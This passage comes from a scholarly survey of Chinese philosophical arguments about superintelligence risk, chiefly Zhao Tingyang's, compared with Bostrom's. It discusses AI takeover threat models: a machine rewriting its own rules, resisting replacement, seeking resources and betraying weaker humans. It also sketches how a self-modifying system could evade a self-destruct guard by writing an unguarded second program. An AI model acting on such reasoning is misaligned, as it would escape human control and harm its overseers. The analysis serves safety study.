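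The resemblance is therefore mostly at rank 5 on the scale of evidence, although both arguments use the succession of generations to deny that anyone becomes extinct. Other sources for the idea were available. Samuel Butler wrote in 1863 that people were creating their own successors, and Marvin Minsky ended a 1994 article in *Scientific American* by saying that robots would inherit the earth but would be our children. Zhai could also have reached the idea from his own premises, since "child" is an obvious word for a person whom people have made. *Get Real* has a chapter on cybersex and reproduction, so he had already thought about technology changing how people have children, though the chapter title is weak evidence for anything more.

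Zhai's later work implies that the descendants are less likely ever to exist. In a paper on brain–computer interfaces, Zhai (2023) opposes implants, and one of his main reasons is that we poorly understand how consciousness arises and implants might erase it. In *Why Artificial Intelligence Lacks Consciousness*, Zhai (2026) argues that consciousness cannot be replicated, so AI should be seen as an extension of human abilities. He now describes consciousness as emerging from the biological activity of neurons, and gives quantum processes only a "potential" role. If he is right, no machine will ever meet the condition in Z5. He also claims that AI is incapable of creative breakthroughs, which is a claim about capability that a machine could disprove without being conscious.

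## Zhao Tingyang from 2018

Zhao Tingyang (赵汀阳), a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, fears that a conscious machine would take humanity's place in the world, whereas Zhai and Peng were ready to welcome one as humanity's descendant. He made the case in *人工智能"革命"的"近忧"和"远虑"* ("The 'Near Worries' and 'Distant Concerns' of the AI 'Revolution'"), published in the journal Philosophical Trends (哲学动态) in April 2018. The title plays on a saying of Confucius that people who give no thought to the distant future will soon have worries close at hand.

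Jeffrey Ding devoted an issue of his translation newsletter to the essay that year, under the headline *The Bostrom of China?* Ding was a graduate student at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, but he mentions Bostrom only in the headline. The comparison fits Zhao's role as a prominent philosopher who treats superintelligence as an existential risk, but it fits his argument much less well. Zhao thinks the danger begins when a machine becomes self-aware, while Bostrom's argument does not require self-awareness.

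### The near worries

Zhao starts with the self-driving car, a case that Hou Naizhen (侯乃禎, 2022) describes in a Japanese survey, *中国国内のAI倫理研究の現状について* ("On the Current State of AI Ethics Research in China"). A fully autonomous car meets a pedestrian who is breaking the traffic rules, and it must protect either the pedestrian or its passengers. Until engineers can build a car that protects both, people will be unhappy with any rule for making that choice. Ding notes that Zhao distinguishes this from the trolley problem, the puzzle about diverting a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five.

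Zhao's next worry is unemployment, and he faults Marx for failing to predict high technology. Machines might produce so much wealth that people who want to work find nothing to do, which Zhao sees as a loss of meaning in life. He also fears that people will stop needing one another, and he warns of AI weapons. Ding counts four worries and Hou three, because Hou combines the last two.

Zhao has since written about effects of AI that do not require a superintelligence. He thinks mass unemployment would probably be temporary, as in earlier technological revolutions, but he expects the loss of the experience of work to last. He also thinks people who get everything from machines may lose interest in each other.

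### A machine that can question its own rules

The distant concern is a machine that can invent a language and reflect on its whole system. According to Hou, Zhao compares it to a god and calls it a fatal danger, because humanity would lose its position in the world. Zhao (2019), in *How Could AI Develop Its Self-consciousness?*, gave more of the reasoning nine months later. Together with his later statements, it yields this argument:

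- ZT1. Greater ability alone does not make a machine dangerous. People can control any machine that lacks self-awareness.
- ZT2. Today's AI is a Turing machine, a device that follows fixed rules, and it cannot step back and examine those rules.
- ZT3. Natural language can describe and question itself, as when people write dictionaries and grammars, and this makes self-awareness possible.
- ZT4. A machine that invented an all-purpose language of its own, as powerful as natural language, could examine its own rules and write new ones.
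- ZT5. It would then have a will and interests of its own, and could rewrite both its program and society's rules to serve them.
- ZT6. Since it would also be far more powerful than people, it would set the terms of the world.
- ZT7. So humanity would lose its standing, even if the machine treated people kindly.

Zhao supports ZT2 with a comparison to mathematics. In 1931 Kurt Gödel gave every formula of arithmetic a number, so that statements about numbers could also serve as statements about formulas. He then built a sentence that amounts to "this sentence has no proof in this system". If the system is consistent, the sentence has no proof in it and is therefore true. Zhao thinks the system would never have produced this sentence by itself, and that Gödel had to force it to reflect. He thinks that, similarly, a Turing machine will not start to reflect on its own rules unless scientists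 give it the ability.

The comparison is weaker than it looks. Gödel's sentence is an ordinary statement of arithmetic that a computer can construct. Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that for any computable operation on programs, some program applies that operation to its own text. Computers also keep programs in the same memory as data, so a program can rewrite itself. Some part of the system, such as the processor's basic instructions, always stays fixed, but human neurons also obey physical laws that they can't change.

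Zhao could rightly reply that processing one's own text is not the same as being aware of it, but the harm in ZT5 comes from the rewriting, which a machine could do without awareness.

ZT3 has a different problem. Zhao has written that a machine able to answer questions with a human level of thought would count as a thinking being. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges in five-minute text conversations took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. If human-level conversation is enough for self-awareness, such models may already have it. If not, Zhao needs another reason to connect language with self-awareness. ZT4 offers a partial answer, since these models learned human language rather than inventing their own. But people also learn their language from others, and it is not clear why a self-aware machine would have to invent its own.

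Zhao and Bostrom draw different conclusions from a machine that calculates pi. Zhao says that a Turing machine asked for the last digit of pi will calculate for ever, while a person sees that the question is hopeless and drops it. He takes the endless calculation as a sign of the machine's limits, though a program could also contain the proof that pi has no last digit. Bostrom considers a machine that computes pi dangerous because it does not evaluate whether its goal is worth pursuing, and if he is right about this machine, ZT1 is false.

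### Why Zhao would not teach it human values

Zhao opposes giving the machine good values, which is the usual form of motivation selection. He argues that a machine would be most dangerous if it could learn human desires, emotions and values, because these are the source of all hostility. He later added three objections. First, people disagree about values, so a machine that adopted one set would oppose everyone who held another. Second, machines with emotions and values would make human conflicts worse. Third, a superintelligence would probably delete any ethical code that served only human interests, much as people remove a computer virus.

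The first objection is serious, and Bostrom discusses the same problem. The third depends on how the machine relates to its values. Bostrom argues that an agent has a reason to keep its present goals, so a machine whose final goal was human welfare would protect that goal. Zhao's machine deletes its code because it already wants something else, its own freedom. Zhao treats installed values as a restraint on an existing will, while Bostrom tries to shape the will itself.

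Zhao concludes that if a superintelligence appears, people should hope that it has no desires or values. He recalls the line "I have lost myself" from the *Zhuangzi* and the story of the Monkey King, a rebellious immortal in the novel *Journey to the West*. The gods imprisoned the Monkey King under a mountain but still feared him, and he stopped being a threat only when he became a Buddha.

A mind with no preferences would have no reason to delete its ethical code or rewrite society's rules, so ZT5 would not apply to it. Zhao seems to have two accounts of the danger, one based on self-awareness and the other on desire. The second is closer to Bostrom's, but it does not solve the problem Bostrom raises. People would still build a machine without preferences to perform some task, and even a simple task can give it a reason to seek resources.

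### Energy, a self-destruct device and a world order

Ding lists three of Zhao's safety conditions. One is practically boundless energy, for example from very efficient solar power, so that people and superintelligence do not compete for resources. This condition assumes that the machine will seek resources, as Bostrom predicts in his instrumental convergence thesis, but also that it can have enough. Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, and the Earth receives nearly 9,000 times as much from the sun. A machine that began at humanity's present level and doubled its use every year would need all of that sunlight after about 13 years, and the sun's entire output after 44. Abundant energy would therefore help if the machine's demand were limited, but would only delay the conflict if its demand kept growing.

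Zhao also proposes building a kind of bomb into the system that would destroy it if it tried to modify its own programming. The nearest thing in Bostrom is the tripwire, a form of capability control that shuts a machine down when it shows signs of danger.

A guard program can easily detect a change to a protected file by comparing the file with a stored fingerprint. But the machine could leave its own file alone and write a second program with no bomb in it. The guard could not reliably recognise such a program by what it would do, because Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. A system that keeps learning also changes its own settings constantly, so the bomb needs some way to distinguish learning from rebellion. Zhao's ZT4 adds to the problem, since a machine that can reinterpret every program can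 presumably reinterpret the one meant to destroy it.

Zhao may have given up on the device. In *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures*, the Fudan University philosopher Yang (2025) writes that the proposer of a "Gödel bomb" against superintelligence has abandoned the idea. Yang's abstract does not name the proposer, but Zhao's interest in Gödel and his self-destruct mechanism make him the most likely candidate. Zhao did become less confident about remedies in general. Recommending Yang's book in the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *New Book Release丨Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), he wrote that all strategies "have their shortcomings and may prove ineffective".

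Zhao's most distinctive remedy is a world order based on "all under heaven" (天下, *tianxia*), an ancient Chinese idea that he had turned into a political theory in his 2005 book *The Tianxia System*. In *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*, Xuejian Zhou describes it as a system that leaves nobody outside, keeps the peace and serves the shared interests of different cultures. It would have the authority to stop high-risk activities anywhere and to control capital and power.

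Zhao's reason is that choices that are rational for each party can be irrational for all of them together. Suppose a country would gain 1 unit from building a risky system that has a 1% chance of causing a worldwide loss of 1,000 units. The expected worldwide loss is 10 units, so a world authority that counted everyone's losses would decide against building it. But if the country would bear only 5% of the loss, its own expected loss is 0.5 units, which is less than its gain, so it goes ahead.

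This is a good argument for some form of global control, but it does not show that the control has to be *tianxia*. A treaty with inspections could change the country's calculation too. The main doubt is whether the system would work in practice, which Zhou acknowledges by writing that it would limit high-risk behaviour "theoretically (hopefully in practice as well)". The political scientist William Callahan argued in 2008 that Zhao's *tianxia* could turn out to be a new hegemony. Zhao himself fears a small class that uses AI to keep power for ever, and such a class would have an obvious reason to try to control a world authority over AI.

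### Which premises come from where

Kurzweil's, Bostrom's and Harari's books were all available in Chinese by April 2018, so on dates alone any of them could be a source. Zhao had already published on AI in 2016, in *终极问题：智能的分叉* ("The Ultimate Question: The Forking of Intelligence"), so he may have met the Western arguments well before the 2018 essay.

Neither Ding nor Hou connects any of the essay's claims with Bostrom, Kurzweil or Harari. Hou says that another philosopher, Wang Tian'en (王天恩), builds on Bostrom but doesn't say this of Zhao, which is slight evidence that the essay doesn't openly rely on Bostrom. But neither summary reproduces the essay's notes, where a citation would most likely appear. We therefore don't know whether Zhao cites any of the three, and for now only the content of his claims can suggest where they came from.

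| Zhao's claim | In Bostrom | In Zhao's earlier work | Other possible sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence could end humanity | Yes | No clear match | Hawking, films |
| Danger starts with self-awareness | No | No clear match | Robot stories, such as the one Xiong summarised in 1963 |
| Language makes reflection possible | No | Yes, on the word "not" | Turing and Gödel |
| Machines and people compete for energy | Yes | No clear match | The same robot story |
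| A device destroys a machine that changes itself | Tripwires are similar | No clear match | Engineering, films |
| Only a world order can control the risk | A "singleton" is similar | Yes, *tianxia* | Earlier plans for world government |
| Even a kind machine would take humanity's place | Not in this form | Yes, on making | Williamson's story of 1947 |

Zhao had already argued in 2016 that "not" was the first philosophical word, because someone who can say no to what exists can think of other possibilities. A machine that rejects its given rules in ZT4 does the same. The premise that a Turing machine can't reach this point resembles earlier Western arguments. J. R. Lucas used Gödel's theorem in 1961 to argue that minds are not machines, and Roger Penrose later developed the argument. They concluded that no computer will ever match a mind, but Zhao thinks scientists might build a "super-Turing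 machine" that does.

ZT6 and ZT7 depend on Zhao's ontology, his theory of what it is to exist. In a 2013 book he replaced Descartes's "I think" with "I make" (*facio*) as the starting point of philosophy. If people are above all the beings who make their own institutions and future, a premise absent from Bostrom's argument, then a machine that took over the making would also take over what defines them.

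Zhao later connected this idea with the *Book of Changes*. He takes from it the principle that everything people make should serve the continuation of life (生生, *shengsheng*), and concludes that nobody should develop a technology capable of destroying the species or civilisation. In *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, Song uses Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism to explain why some Chinese philosophers are less alarmed about AI than Western ones. Zhao draws on the same traditions but is as alarmed as the Western philosophers.

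His rule is also stricter than Bostrom's, which is to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe from any cause. If superintelligence reduced the overall chance of catastrophe from 10% to 5% by helping to prevent other disasters, Bostrom's rule would favour building it, while Zhao's would still forbid it.

Zhao's and Bostrom's political proposals are closer. Bostrom's "singleton" could be a world government as well as a machine, and he had argued by 2006 that a singleton could prevent arms races. He also argued for much stronger global governance against dangerous technologies, but only in 2019, after Zhao's essay. Zhao's *tianxia* theory dates from 2005 and began as an answer to international conflict, so he probably just applied it to a new danger.

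Kurzweil's influence is easier to see, although Zhao mostly disagrees with him. Zhao uses "singularity" for the moment when a machine becomes self-aware. He accepts that technology is accelerating, but denies that better functions add up to a higher kind of being, and points out that many fish and reptiles evolved nearly perfect functions without becoming anything more. His argument challenges the step from faster computers to the singularity, so he must have known Kurzweil's forecast or a popular version of it. The example from evolution is a poor one, however, because humans descend from fish through many small changes, so at least one line of fish did produce a higher kind of being.

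Harari is the best match for Zhao's later worry about inequality. Zhao expects a privileged class to keep longer lives and greater intelligence for itself, and thinks that wars over these upgrades may destroy humanity before any superintelligence can. A division between upgraded and ordinary people is a central theme of Harari's *Homo Deus*. But Francis Fukuyama raised a similar fear about genetic engineering in 2002, and Zhao adds his own argument that technology can never make goods such as power and status plentiful, because they lose their value when everyone has them.

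### The ontological event

In 2022 the Commercial Press in Beijing published Zhao's short book *人工智能的神话或悲歌* (*The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence*). According to Zhou, the first two chapters develop the dangers and safety conditions described in the 2018 essay, and the third takes up the 2019 argument about language. The "myth" is the appearance of a superintelligence that ends humanity's position as the subject of its own history, and the "elegy" is for the people who lose that position.

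In the book, Zhao defines superintelligence as AI that is more capable than general AI and is also self-conscious. Under this definition, unlike Bostrom's, a machine that outperformed people at everything but was not self-conscious would not be a superintelligence, and by ZT1 it would not be a threat.

Zhao calls the arrival of superintelligence an "ontological event" (存在论事件), by which he means one that changes which beings there are and what standing they have, not only what happens to existing beings. He names the resulting problem "de-existence" because the new being's existence could end ours. Elsewhere he puts gene editing in the same category because it would also alter what a human being is.

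An ontological event differs from an existential risk. An asteroid that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe but would not bring a new kind of being into the world. A mindless machine that turned the planet into paperclips would be a catastrophe for Bostrom, but Zhao's theory does not cover it. Zhao's concept applies to a case that Bostrom's may miss, in which a kind and competent machine rules for ever over healthy, safe people. By Bostrom's definition, this is an existential catastrophe only if it permanently destroys humanity's potential, and some people would say that such a world fulfils that potential. Zhao thinks that people in that world would live on but lose their sovereignty, and with it their value.

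Many religious people might disagree, since they have long believed in a ruler far more powerful than themselves without finding their lives worthless. Zhao could answer that their God made them for a purpose and gave them a special place in creation, while a machine built by people would have no obligation to give them either.

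## Three philosophers on AI as a threat to humanity, 2020

Two years after Zhao's essay, three Chinese philosophers published papers on whether AI threatens humanity, and each used Bostrom differently. Wang Tian'en (王天恩) adopted Bostrom's concept of existential risk, Fang Xudong (方旭东) put Bostrom's name in a subtitle, and Peng Guoxiang (彭国翔) rejected an assumption he found behind the fear of conscious machines. The accounts of their arguments below come from Hou's Japanese survey, which gives each philosopher's conclusion and main reasons but not his notes.

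### Wang Tian'en and the ethics of making a world

Building on Bostrom's research, Wang Tian'en argues that AI could devastate humanity as a whole, which he calls an existential risk (存在性风险). He considers two remedies, building moral rules into the machine and giving it human values. Both are forms of what Bostrom calls motivation selection, and Wang finds both difficult in theory and in practice. It is hard to say what values a person should have, and harder to say which human values a machine should have.

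The problem would remain even if everyone were sure of their own values. Suppose one citizen ranks safety first, then freedom, then prosperity. A second ranks freedom first, then prosperity, then safety, and a third ranks prosperity first, then safety, then freedom. Two of the three prefer safety to freedom, two prefer freedom to prosperity, and two prefer prosperity to safety. An engineer who wanted the machine to follow the majority would have no consistent ranking to program into it.

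Wang thinks a future superintelligent AI could help with such problems. This resembles Bostrom's indirect normativity, which gives the machine a procedure instead of a finished list of values. Wang may have taken the idea from Bostrom, though Hou does not make that connection. But people would have to trust the machine's advice before they had solved the problem that makes it untrustworthy. Bostrom's proposal has a smaller version of this difficulty, because someone still has to give the machine the right procedure.

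Wang's more distinctive claim is that traditional ethics cannot simply be applied to existential risk. He argues that people are now playing God by constructing a world of artefacts, so they need an ethics for makers of worlds (创世伦理) and should consider AI and its consequences as a creator would. He makes this claim with good reason. Ordinary ethics is mostly about how to treat others who already exist, but the designer of a mind also decides who will exist and what they will want. Taking the creator's point of view makes the designer responsible for more, but it doesn't settle which values to choose. The image of a creator suggests the Bible, but it doesn't identify a particular source, because Chinese myth also has a maker of people, the goddess Nüwa, who formed them from clay.

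### JeeLoo Liu's robot rules

Fang is a philosopher at East China Normal University in Shanghai. The title of his paper refers to "a possible contribution" of Confucianism to AI ethics, and the subtitle is "thinking by way of Bostrom" (经由博斯特罗姆而思). He transliterates Bostrom's name differently from the CITIC edition of *Superintelligence*, which is slight evidence that he did not take the transliteration from that edition.

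The criticism that Hou reports concerns another philosopher, JeeLoo Liu (刘纪璐) of California State University, Fullerton. She presented a paper on Confucian robots in English in 2017, and a Chinese journal published a translation in 2018. In a later version, *Confucian Robotic Ethics* (2023), Liu explains why she thinks Asimov's laws are inadequate. His First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. In the trolley problem, a robot breaks this law whatever it does. Liu also cites an experiment by Alan Winfield and colleagues, in which a robot had to stop other robots, standing in for people, from falling into a hole. It succeeded when there was one to save, but when there were two, it dithered in almost half the trials and let both fall.

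The version that reached China in 2018 had three rules, each based on a virtue in the *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius.

- Loyalty (忠): a robot must first and foremost fulfil its assigned role.
- Reciprocity (恕): it must not do to people what they would most dislike if it has other options.
- Humanity (仁): it must help people who are trying to become morally better, unless this breaks the other two rules, and it must refuse to help with evil plans.

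Liu puts loyalty first because she wants potentially very powerful machines to have narrow jobs. A self-driving car's job is to protect its passengers, so it must not sacrifice them even to save a school bus. In the trolley case, a robot driver should pull the lever to save the five, but a robot passing by should do nothing. In Bostrom's terms, the loyalty rule is close to domesticity, and writing all three rules into the machine is direct specification.

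One of Liu's examples of loyalty is more useful for safety than the rule she derives from it. Confucius praised Ziwen, a minister who took office three times without showing joy, lost it three times without resentment, and always explained his policies to his successor. A machine like Ziwen would let people replace it. By Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, most machines with a goal would have a reason to resist being replaced. A robot that followed Liu's rule and made fulfilling its role its first duty would also have a reason to resist, because it could not fulfil that role once someone had switched it off.

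### Fang's two objections

Fang argues that a robot that never acts on its own idea of what is best must have very low intelligence, and so is an ordinary machine and not AI. This confuses what a machine can do with what it tries to do. A brilliant accountant, for example, can decline to give medical advice. According to the orthogonality thesis, even a superintelligence could have the goal of staying within its role, although giving it that goal might be very difficult. Fang seems to disagree on this point with the philosopher named in his subtitle.

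His objection works better against Du Yanyong's (杜严勇) 2016 proposal to limit both the uses of AI and its level of intelligence. This is capability control, and a limit strict enough to make a machine safe may also remove most of the reasons for building it.

Fang also objects that putting loyalty first can make a robot morally indifferent, whereas Confucians praise action that comes from humanity or conscience. Hou illustrates the conflict with a passage from Mencius, the most influential Confucian after Confucius. Mencius wrote that anyone who suddenly saw a small child about to fall into a well would feel alarm and pity.

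Suppose a robot whose role is to clean follows Liu's three rules and is working near the well. The reciprocity rule permits it to save the child but does not require it to. The humanity rule covers help with moral improvement, and in the 2023 version Liu says such help must follow a person's explicit request or command. The robot therefore goes on cleaning. The 2023 version has seven rules, and one of the new ones requires the robot to make the decision most appropriate to the situation, which could justify a rescue. But loyalty still comes "first and foremost", so it is unclear whether the robot may leave its work.

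A robot that acted from compassion would save the child, but it would also have to decide for itself when compassion justified leaving its post. Bostrom's machine also tries to make someone happy, and it does so by putting electrodes in its sponsor's brain. Mencius could rely on compassion because he believed everyone is born with it. Liu grants that robots lack this feeling, and Di Toro (2026) asks in *The Morally Noble Person is not a Tool* whether anyone can give empathy to beings that have no feelings.

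### Peng Guoxiang and the one body

Peng, a scholar of Confucianism, asks in his title whether AI must in the end be a threat to humanity. His argument has five steps.

- P1. People who see AI as a threat fear that it will become conscious.
- P2. They see a conscious machine as a threat because they assume that AI must be a tool under human control.
- P3. This assumption puts humans at the centre, which is incompatible with the doctrine that all things form one body (万物一体).
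- P4. A machine with consciousness and feelings would be a human-like creature.
- P5. So AI will not necessarily be a threat, and it may become a friend.

The doctrine in P3 goes back to the *Zhuangzi* and to the Confucian classic *The Doctrine of the Mean*. Its best-known later defender, the Ming dynasty philosopher Wang Yangming (1472–1529), extended the sympathy people feel for their relatives to birds, animals, plants and even stones.

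Bostrom could accept P5, since he argues only that a superintelligence could destroy humanity. His argument also needs neither P1 nor P2, because its two theses don't require a conscious machine or rank humans above anything else. He makes a value judgement only when he calls the result a catastrophe, and that judgement requires only that human lives matter, not that they matter most. A machine that covered the Earth with computers would also destroy the birds, animals and plants, so someone who regards them and humans as one body has even more reason to fear it.

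The doctrine is also about how people should regard machines, and it gives machines no reason to regard people the same way. Even a superintelligence that believed it might not be safe, because it could sincerely feel at one with humanity and still put its own kind first. Wang Yangming said that people love both plants and animals but can bear to feed plants to animals, and love both animals and people but can bear to slaughter animals to feed their parents. Lin Anwu (林安梧), in *儒家"生命共同体"的哲学与人类和平* ("The Confucian Philosophy of a 'Community of Life' and Human Peace"), likewise describes Confucian benevolence as universal in scope but extending step by step from near to far.

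Peng's objection does apply to warnings that depend on consciousness, such as Zhao's. If people insist on owning a conscious being, they may give it a reason to rebel. The legal scholar Feng Xiang (冯象) had raised a related doubt in a public lecture, which Wenhui Bao reported on 27 April 2019. He said that a master-slave relation lies behind Asimov's laws, and asked whether machines that surpassed people in many fields would still accept it. But Feng was much less hopeful than Peng. He feared that machines would learn self-interest, which he called the first principle of capitalist society, and that this would begin humanity's destruction.

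Confucius advised against making friends with people who are not one's equals, and Di Toro explains that Confucian friendship rests on moral standing. People would therefore need to know a machine's character before befriending it, but by the treacherous turn argument, its good behaviour while it was weak would not reveal this. Wang (2026) raises a different Confucian objection in *A Confucian Critique of AI (Perpetual) Friendship*, arguing against chatbots that offer company round the clock because Confucians value some solitude as time for self-cultivation.

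In a 2020 paper on the same one-body doctrine, Zhu Cheng (朱承) drew a more human-centred conclusion. He agrees that people should stress their unity with AI, but partly because AI imitates people and can count as an extension of human will. Peng, by contrast, wants people to stop thinking of AI as only their instrument, so the doctrine alone does not determine how people should treat AI.

### Coexistence from other premises

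In *从单智慧体社会到多智慧体社会* ("From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society"), Wang Xiaoyang and Ma Xun use evolutionary theory and game theory, rather than Confucianism, to argue that a harmonious society of people and AI is possible.

A simple game shows what such an argument depends on. Suppose people and a machine each gain 3 units in every round they cooperate. If the machine betrays people, it gains 5 in that round, but people then stop cooperating and both sides gain only 1 in every later round. The machine does at least as well by cooperating as long as the chance of another round is at least one half. If people are too weak to retaliate, however, the machine gains 5 in every round by betraying them and has no selfish reason to cooperate. Bostrom's argument concerns a machine with that much power, so its cooperation would depend on its values.

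In *人工智能伦理治理范式* ("The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence"), Xia Yonghong (夏永红) proposes replacing "value alignment", the attempt to make AI follow human values, with "value symbiosis" based on mutual benefit and mutual recognition. This would avoid the problem Wang Tian'en raised of choosing one set of human values in advance. But a machine has to care about mutual recognition before it will practise it. *人工智能价值对齐中的元价值规范探析* ("An Analysis of Meta-value Norms in AI Value Alignment", 2026) replies that symbiosis cannot replace top-down design. It proposes that a system treat every particular goal as incomplete and open to revision, but give the fullest possible reasons for any change.

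The table compares the three papers of 2020 with the Western argument, as far as Hou's summaries allow.

| Premise | Wang Tian'en | Fang | Peng |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could destroy humanity | Accepts | No view reported | Denies only that AI must be a threat |
| Intelligence can go with any goal | Seems to accept, since he thinks values have to be added | In tension with his first objection | No view reported |
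| Almost any goal leads a machine to seek resources | No view reported | No view reported | No view reported |
| Safety depends on shaping what the machine wants | Accepts, but doubts the usual methods | Seems to accept, with humanity ahead of loyalty | Shifts attention to how people regard the machine |
| The danger comes from conscious machines | No such condition reported | No such condition reported | Attributes this view to his opponents |

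The third row matters most for Peng. If a machine does not pursue resources, it has no obvious reason to harm anyone unless it is conscious or hostile, so consciousness is a natural place to look for the danger.

### Less panic in China?

Song, who directs the Berggruen Institute's China Center, writes that people in China have panicked much less than people in the West about existential risks from AI, so Peng's calm may be part of a wider pattern. She thinks this is probably because Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism do not place humans above everything else. Daoist teaching is full of immortals, for example, so a digital being could be another kind of super-being. She adds that people learned from the *Book of Changes* to see change as normal, and that followers of all three traditions are taught to examine themselves first.

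Song also edited a Chinese collection on the subject, published in March 2020 by CITIC, which also published Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. According to the Berggruen Institute's *Intelligence and Wisdom*, the book grew out of dialogues that began in late 2017, and its 17 contributors were versed in the three traditions and in Western philosophy. Their contributions can show what a philosopher can draw from those traditions, but not how most people in China feel. Song gives no figures for how alarmed people are in either place.

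Confucianism may itself be anthropocentric. A Confucian debate in 2018 was about whether the traditional distinction between humans and beasts (人禽之辨) also applies to robots. Dong Ping (董平) argued that the distinction is meant to stress human agency and the dignity of human life, and that AI should develop with the same purpose. Dai Maotang (戴茂堂) and Zuo Hui (左辉) argued that robots cannot be moral because they have no free will. The title of Hans-Georg Moeller's essay in *Humanism, Post-Humanism and Transhumanism in Transcultural Perspective* (2023) includes the phrase "Early Confucian 'Human Supremacy'". Song concedes that human-centred thinking is still common in industrialising China, and that Confucian scholars seem the most alarmed, mainly about the effects of AI and robots on family life and the care of old people.

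Another, simpler explanation for the calm is that, as Song notes, many Chinese philosophers do not believe that machines will become more intelligent than people. Those who hold that view have no reason to fear a superintelligence, whatever place they give humanity in the universe. Chen Xiaoping (陈小平), head of an AI ethics committee and a contributor to Song's book, said in 2019 that the prediction of AI ruling humanity did not come from AI experts and would not come true in the short term. Marxism is another possible cause. Bell (2026), in *How Confucian Communism Can (and Should) Inform Human-Machine Interaction*, describes a political system that is officially Marxist but increasingly draws on Confucian values. Yuan shows that a Marxist can locate the danger in the mode of production rather than in the machine. But Feng, who also argued from a Marxist position, was alarmed.

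The same traditions also support different attitudes. Song writes that AI is not a natural development, so respect for nature may sometimes require people to suppress it. Li Chenyang (李晨阳), another contributor to her book, expects AI to bring "the end of humanity in an important sense", meaning the end of its claim to special status. Di Toro reports that Li takes this calmly, since Daoism recognises differences between humans and other things without drawing sharp distinctions. Li also thinks that Confucian "graded love", which is stronger for those closest to us, can extend to machines, and the online magazine Big Think attributes the same view to Yao Zhongqiu (姚中秋). Gan Chunsong (干春松) is more worried and fears that AI will damage education, because learning depends on emotion and on the bond between teacher and pupil. Zhao's essay in the book describes unlimited technical progress as a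 gamble.

Other Chinese authors have openly warned about AI. In August 2020, Wang Yanyu (王彦雨) warned in *人工智能风险研究* ("Research on AI Risk") that existing governance could hardly contain the growing risks of future AI. He works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and his keywords include Liu Yidong's term "ruin-causing knowledge", so at least part of his framework came from China. Xie (2025) wrote *Artificial Intelligence will not Replace Humans but Could Destroy Them* from a university in Hangzhou.

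All these authors had access to the same ancient traditions, so the traditions alone cannot explain why only some of them are alarmed. They might still explain an average difference between China and the West, if there is one. To test this, researchers could compare Chinese and Western philosophers who think superintelligence equally likely. If Song is right, the Chinese philosophers would be less worried, and most of the gap would disappear among people with similar views on humanity's place in nature. Non-anthropocentric views are also found outside China. In *道德关怀范围的持续扩展* ("The Continuing Expansion of Moral Concern"), Yang Tongjin (杨通进, 2020) reaches a non-anthropocentric ethics for robots through environmental ethics, a field that developed largely in Western universities.

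### A question from abroad

The Chinese traditions could still have supplied the answer to a question that came from abroad, and this fits the 2020 papers fairly well. The one-body doctrine is centuries older than any Western writing on AI, so it certainly arose independently of that writing. But Peng uses the doctrine to answer people who already regard AI as a threat. Hou does not say whom he had in mind, and it could have been Bostrom, Hawking or Zhao.

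The foreign origin of the question is clearer in the other two cases. Wang Tian'en starts from Bostrom's concept. The robot rules that Fang criticises come from a paper written in English in California. It tested Confucian ethics on a puzzle that the British philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. The Berggruen Institute, an American foundation, asked the participants in its dialogues which human values, if any, AI should have. Di Toro finds that Chinese essays on AI ethics very often refer to Western philosophy, while European and North American authors show very little interest in Chinese thought.

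The question can also affect the form of the answer. Liu says that Confucian ethics is not governed by rules, and that deriving rules from the *Analects* takes a "liberal interpretation". She then phrases those rules like Asimov's laws, as things a robot must or must not do. Wu Tongli (吴童立), who also criticised her in 2020, objects that loyalty, reciprocity and humanity describe how a person responds to a community in particular circumstances, and that Liu reduces them to doing one's job, a list of forbidden acts, and asking permission before doing good.

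## The Fudan University reports of 2025 and 2026

Zhai and Peng cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* six times in 2016, and Liu Yuqing and colleagues cited it five times in 2021. In July 2026 a group at Fudan University in Shanghai published a report on the risks of superintelligence with 56 numbered references, none to Bostrom. The philosopher Yang Qingfeng (杨庆峰) led the group, which had produced a first report in 2025. His 2025 writings still mention Bostrom, but mainly as part of the subject's history.

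### Bostrom as history

The group released the first report, Yang's *ASI: Minority Report* (2025), at a forum in Shanghai on 26 April. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, and the minority are the people who think it is a real problem. The summary starts with Good, then moves to Moravec and Bostrom. Yang credits Bostrom's book with arousing public interest, but adds that the issues stayed within "sci-fictional" and "poetic" narratives. He had used these labels in *人工智能科普及其问题* (2024) ("Popularising AI and Its Problems") to distinguish such narratives from scientific ones based on neuroscience and computer science.

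In Yang's account, opinion began to shift when leading AI researchers took up the subject. He cites the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in 2024 that superintelligence able to reason would be unpredictable. Their involvement may explain why people started to listen, but it does not strengthen Bostrom's premises.

Parts of the history look second-hand. Yang dates Good's proposal to 1964 instead of 1965, and says that Moravec raised concerns about a threat to humanity, although Moravec welcomed intelligent machines as humanity's heirs. Good's influence is still clear. The forum's title, given in Fudan University's *Exploring the Ethical Frontier of Machines and Humanity's Future* (2025) as "Ultraintelligent Machine, Technical Imagination and Human Future", begins with Good's term.

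Yang published his main philosophical argument that November in Social Sciences in China (中国社会科学), a leading Chinese journal. In *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析* ("Reflections on the Continuity Theory of AI and an Ontological Analysis"), he names Zhao Tingyang at least six times, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton at least five times and Bostrom at least once. The online version omits the notes, which may contain more citations. Yang lists Bostrom and Hinton among the few scholars who have spoken up about superintelligence. He spells Bostrom's name 鲍斯彻姆. The Chinese edition of *Superintelligence* and the translator of Yudkowsky's paper both spell it differently, so he probably did not copy it from either.

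### Three ruptures

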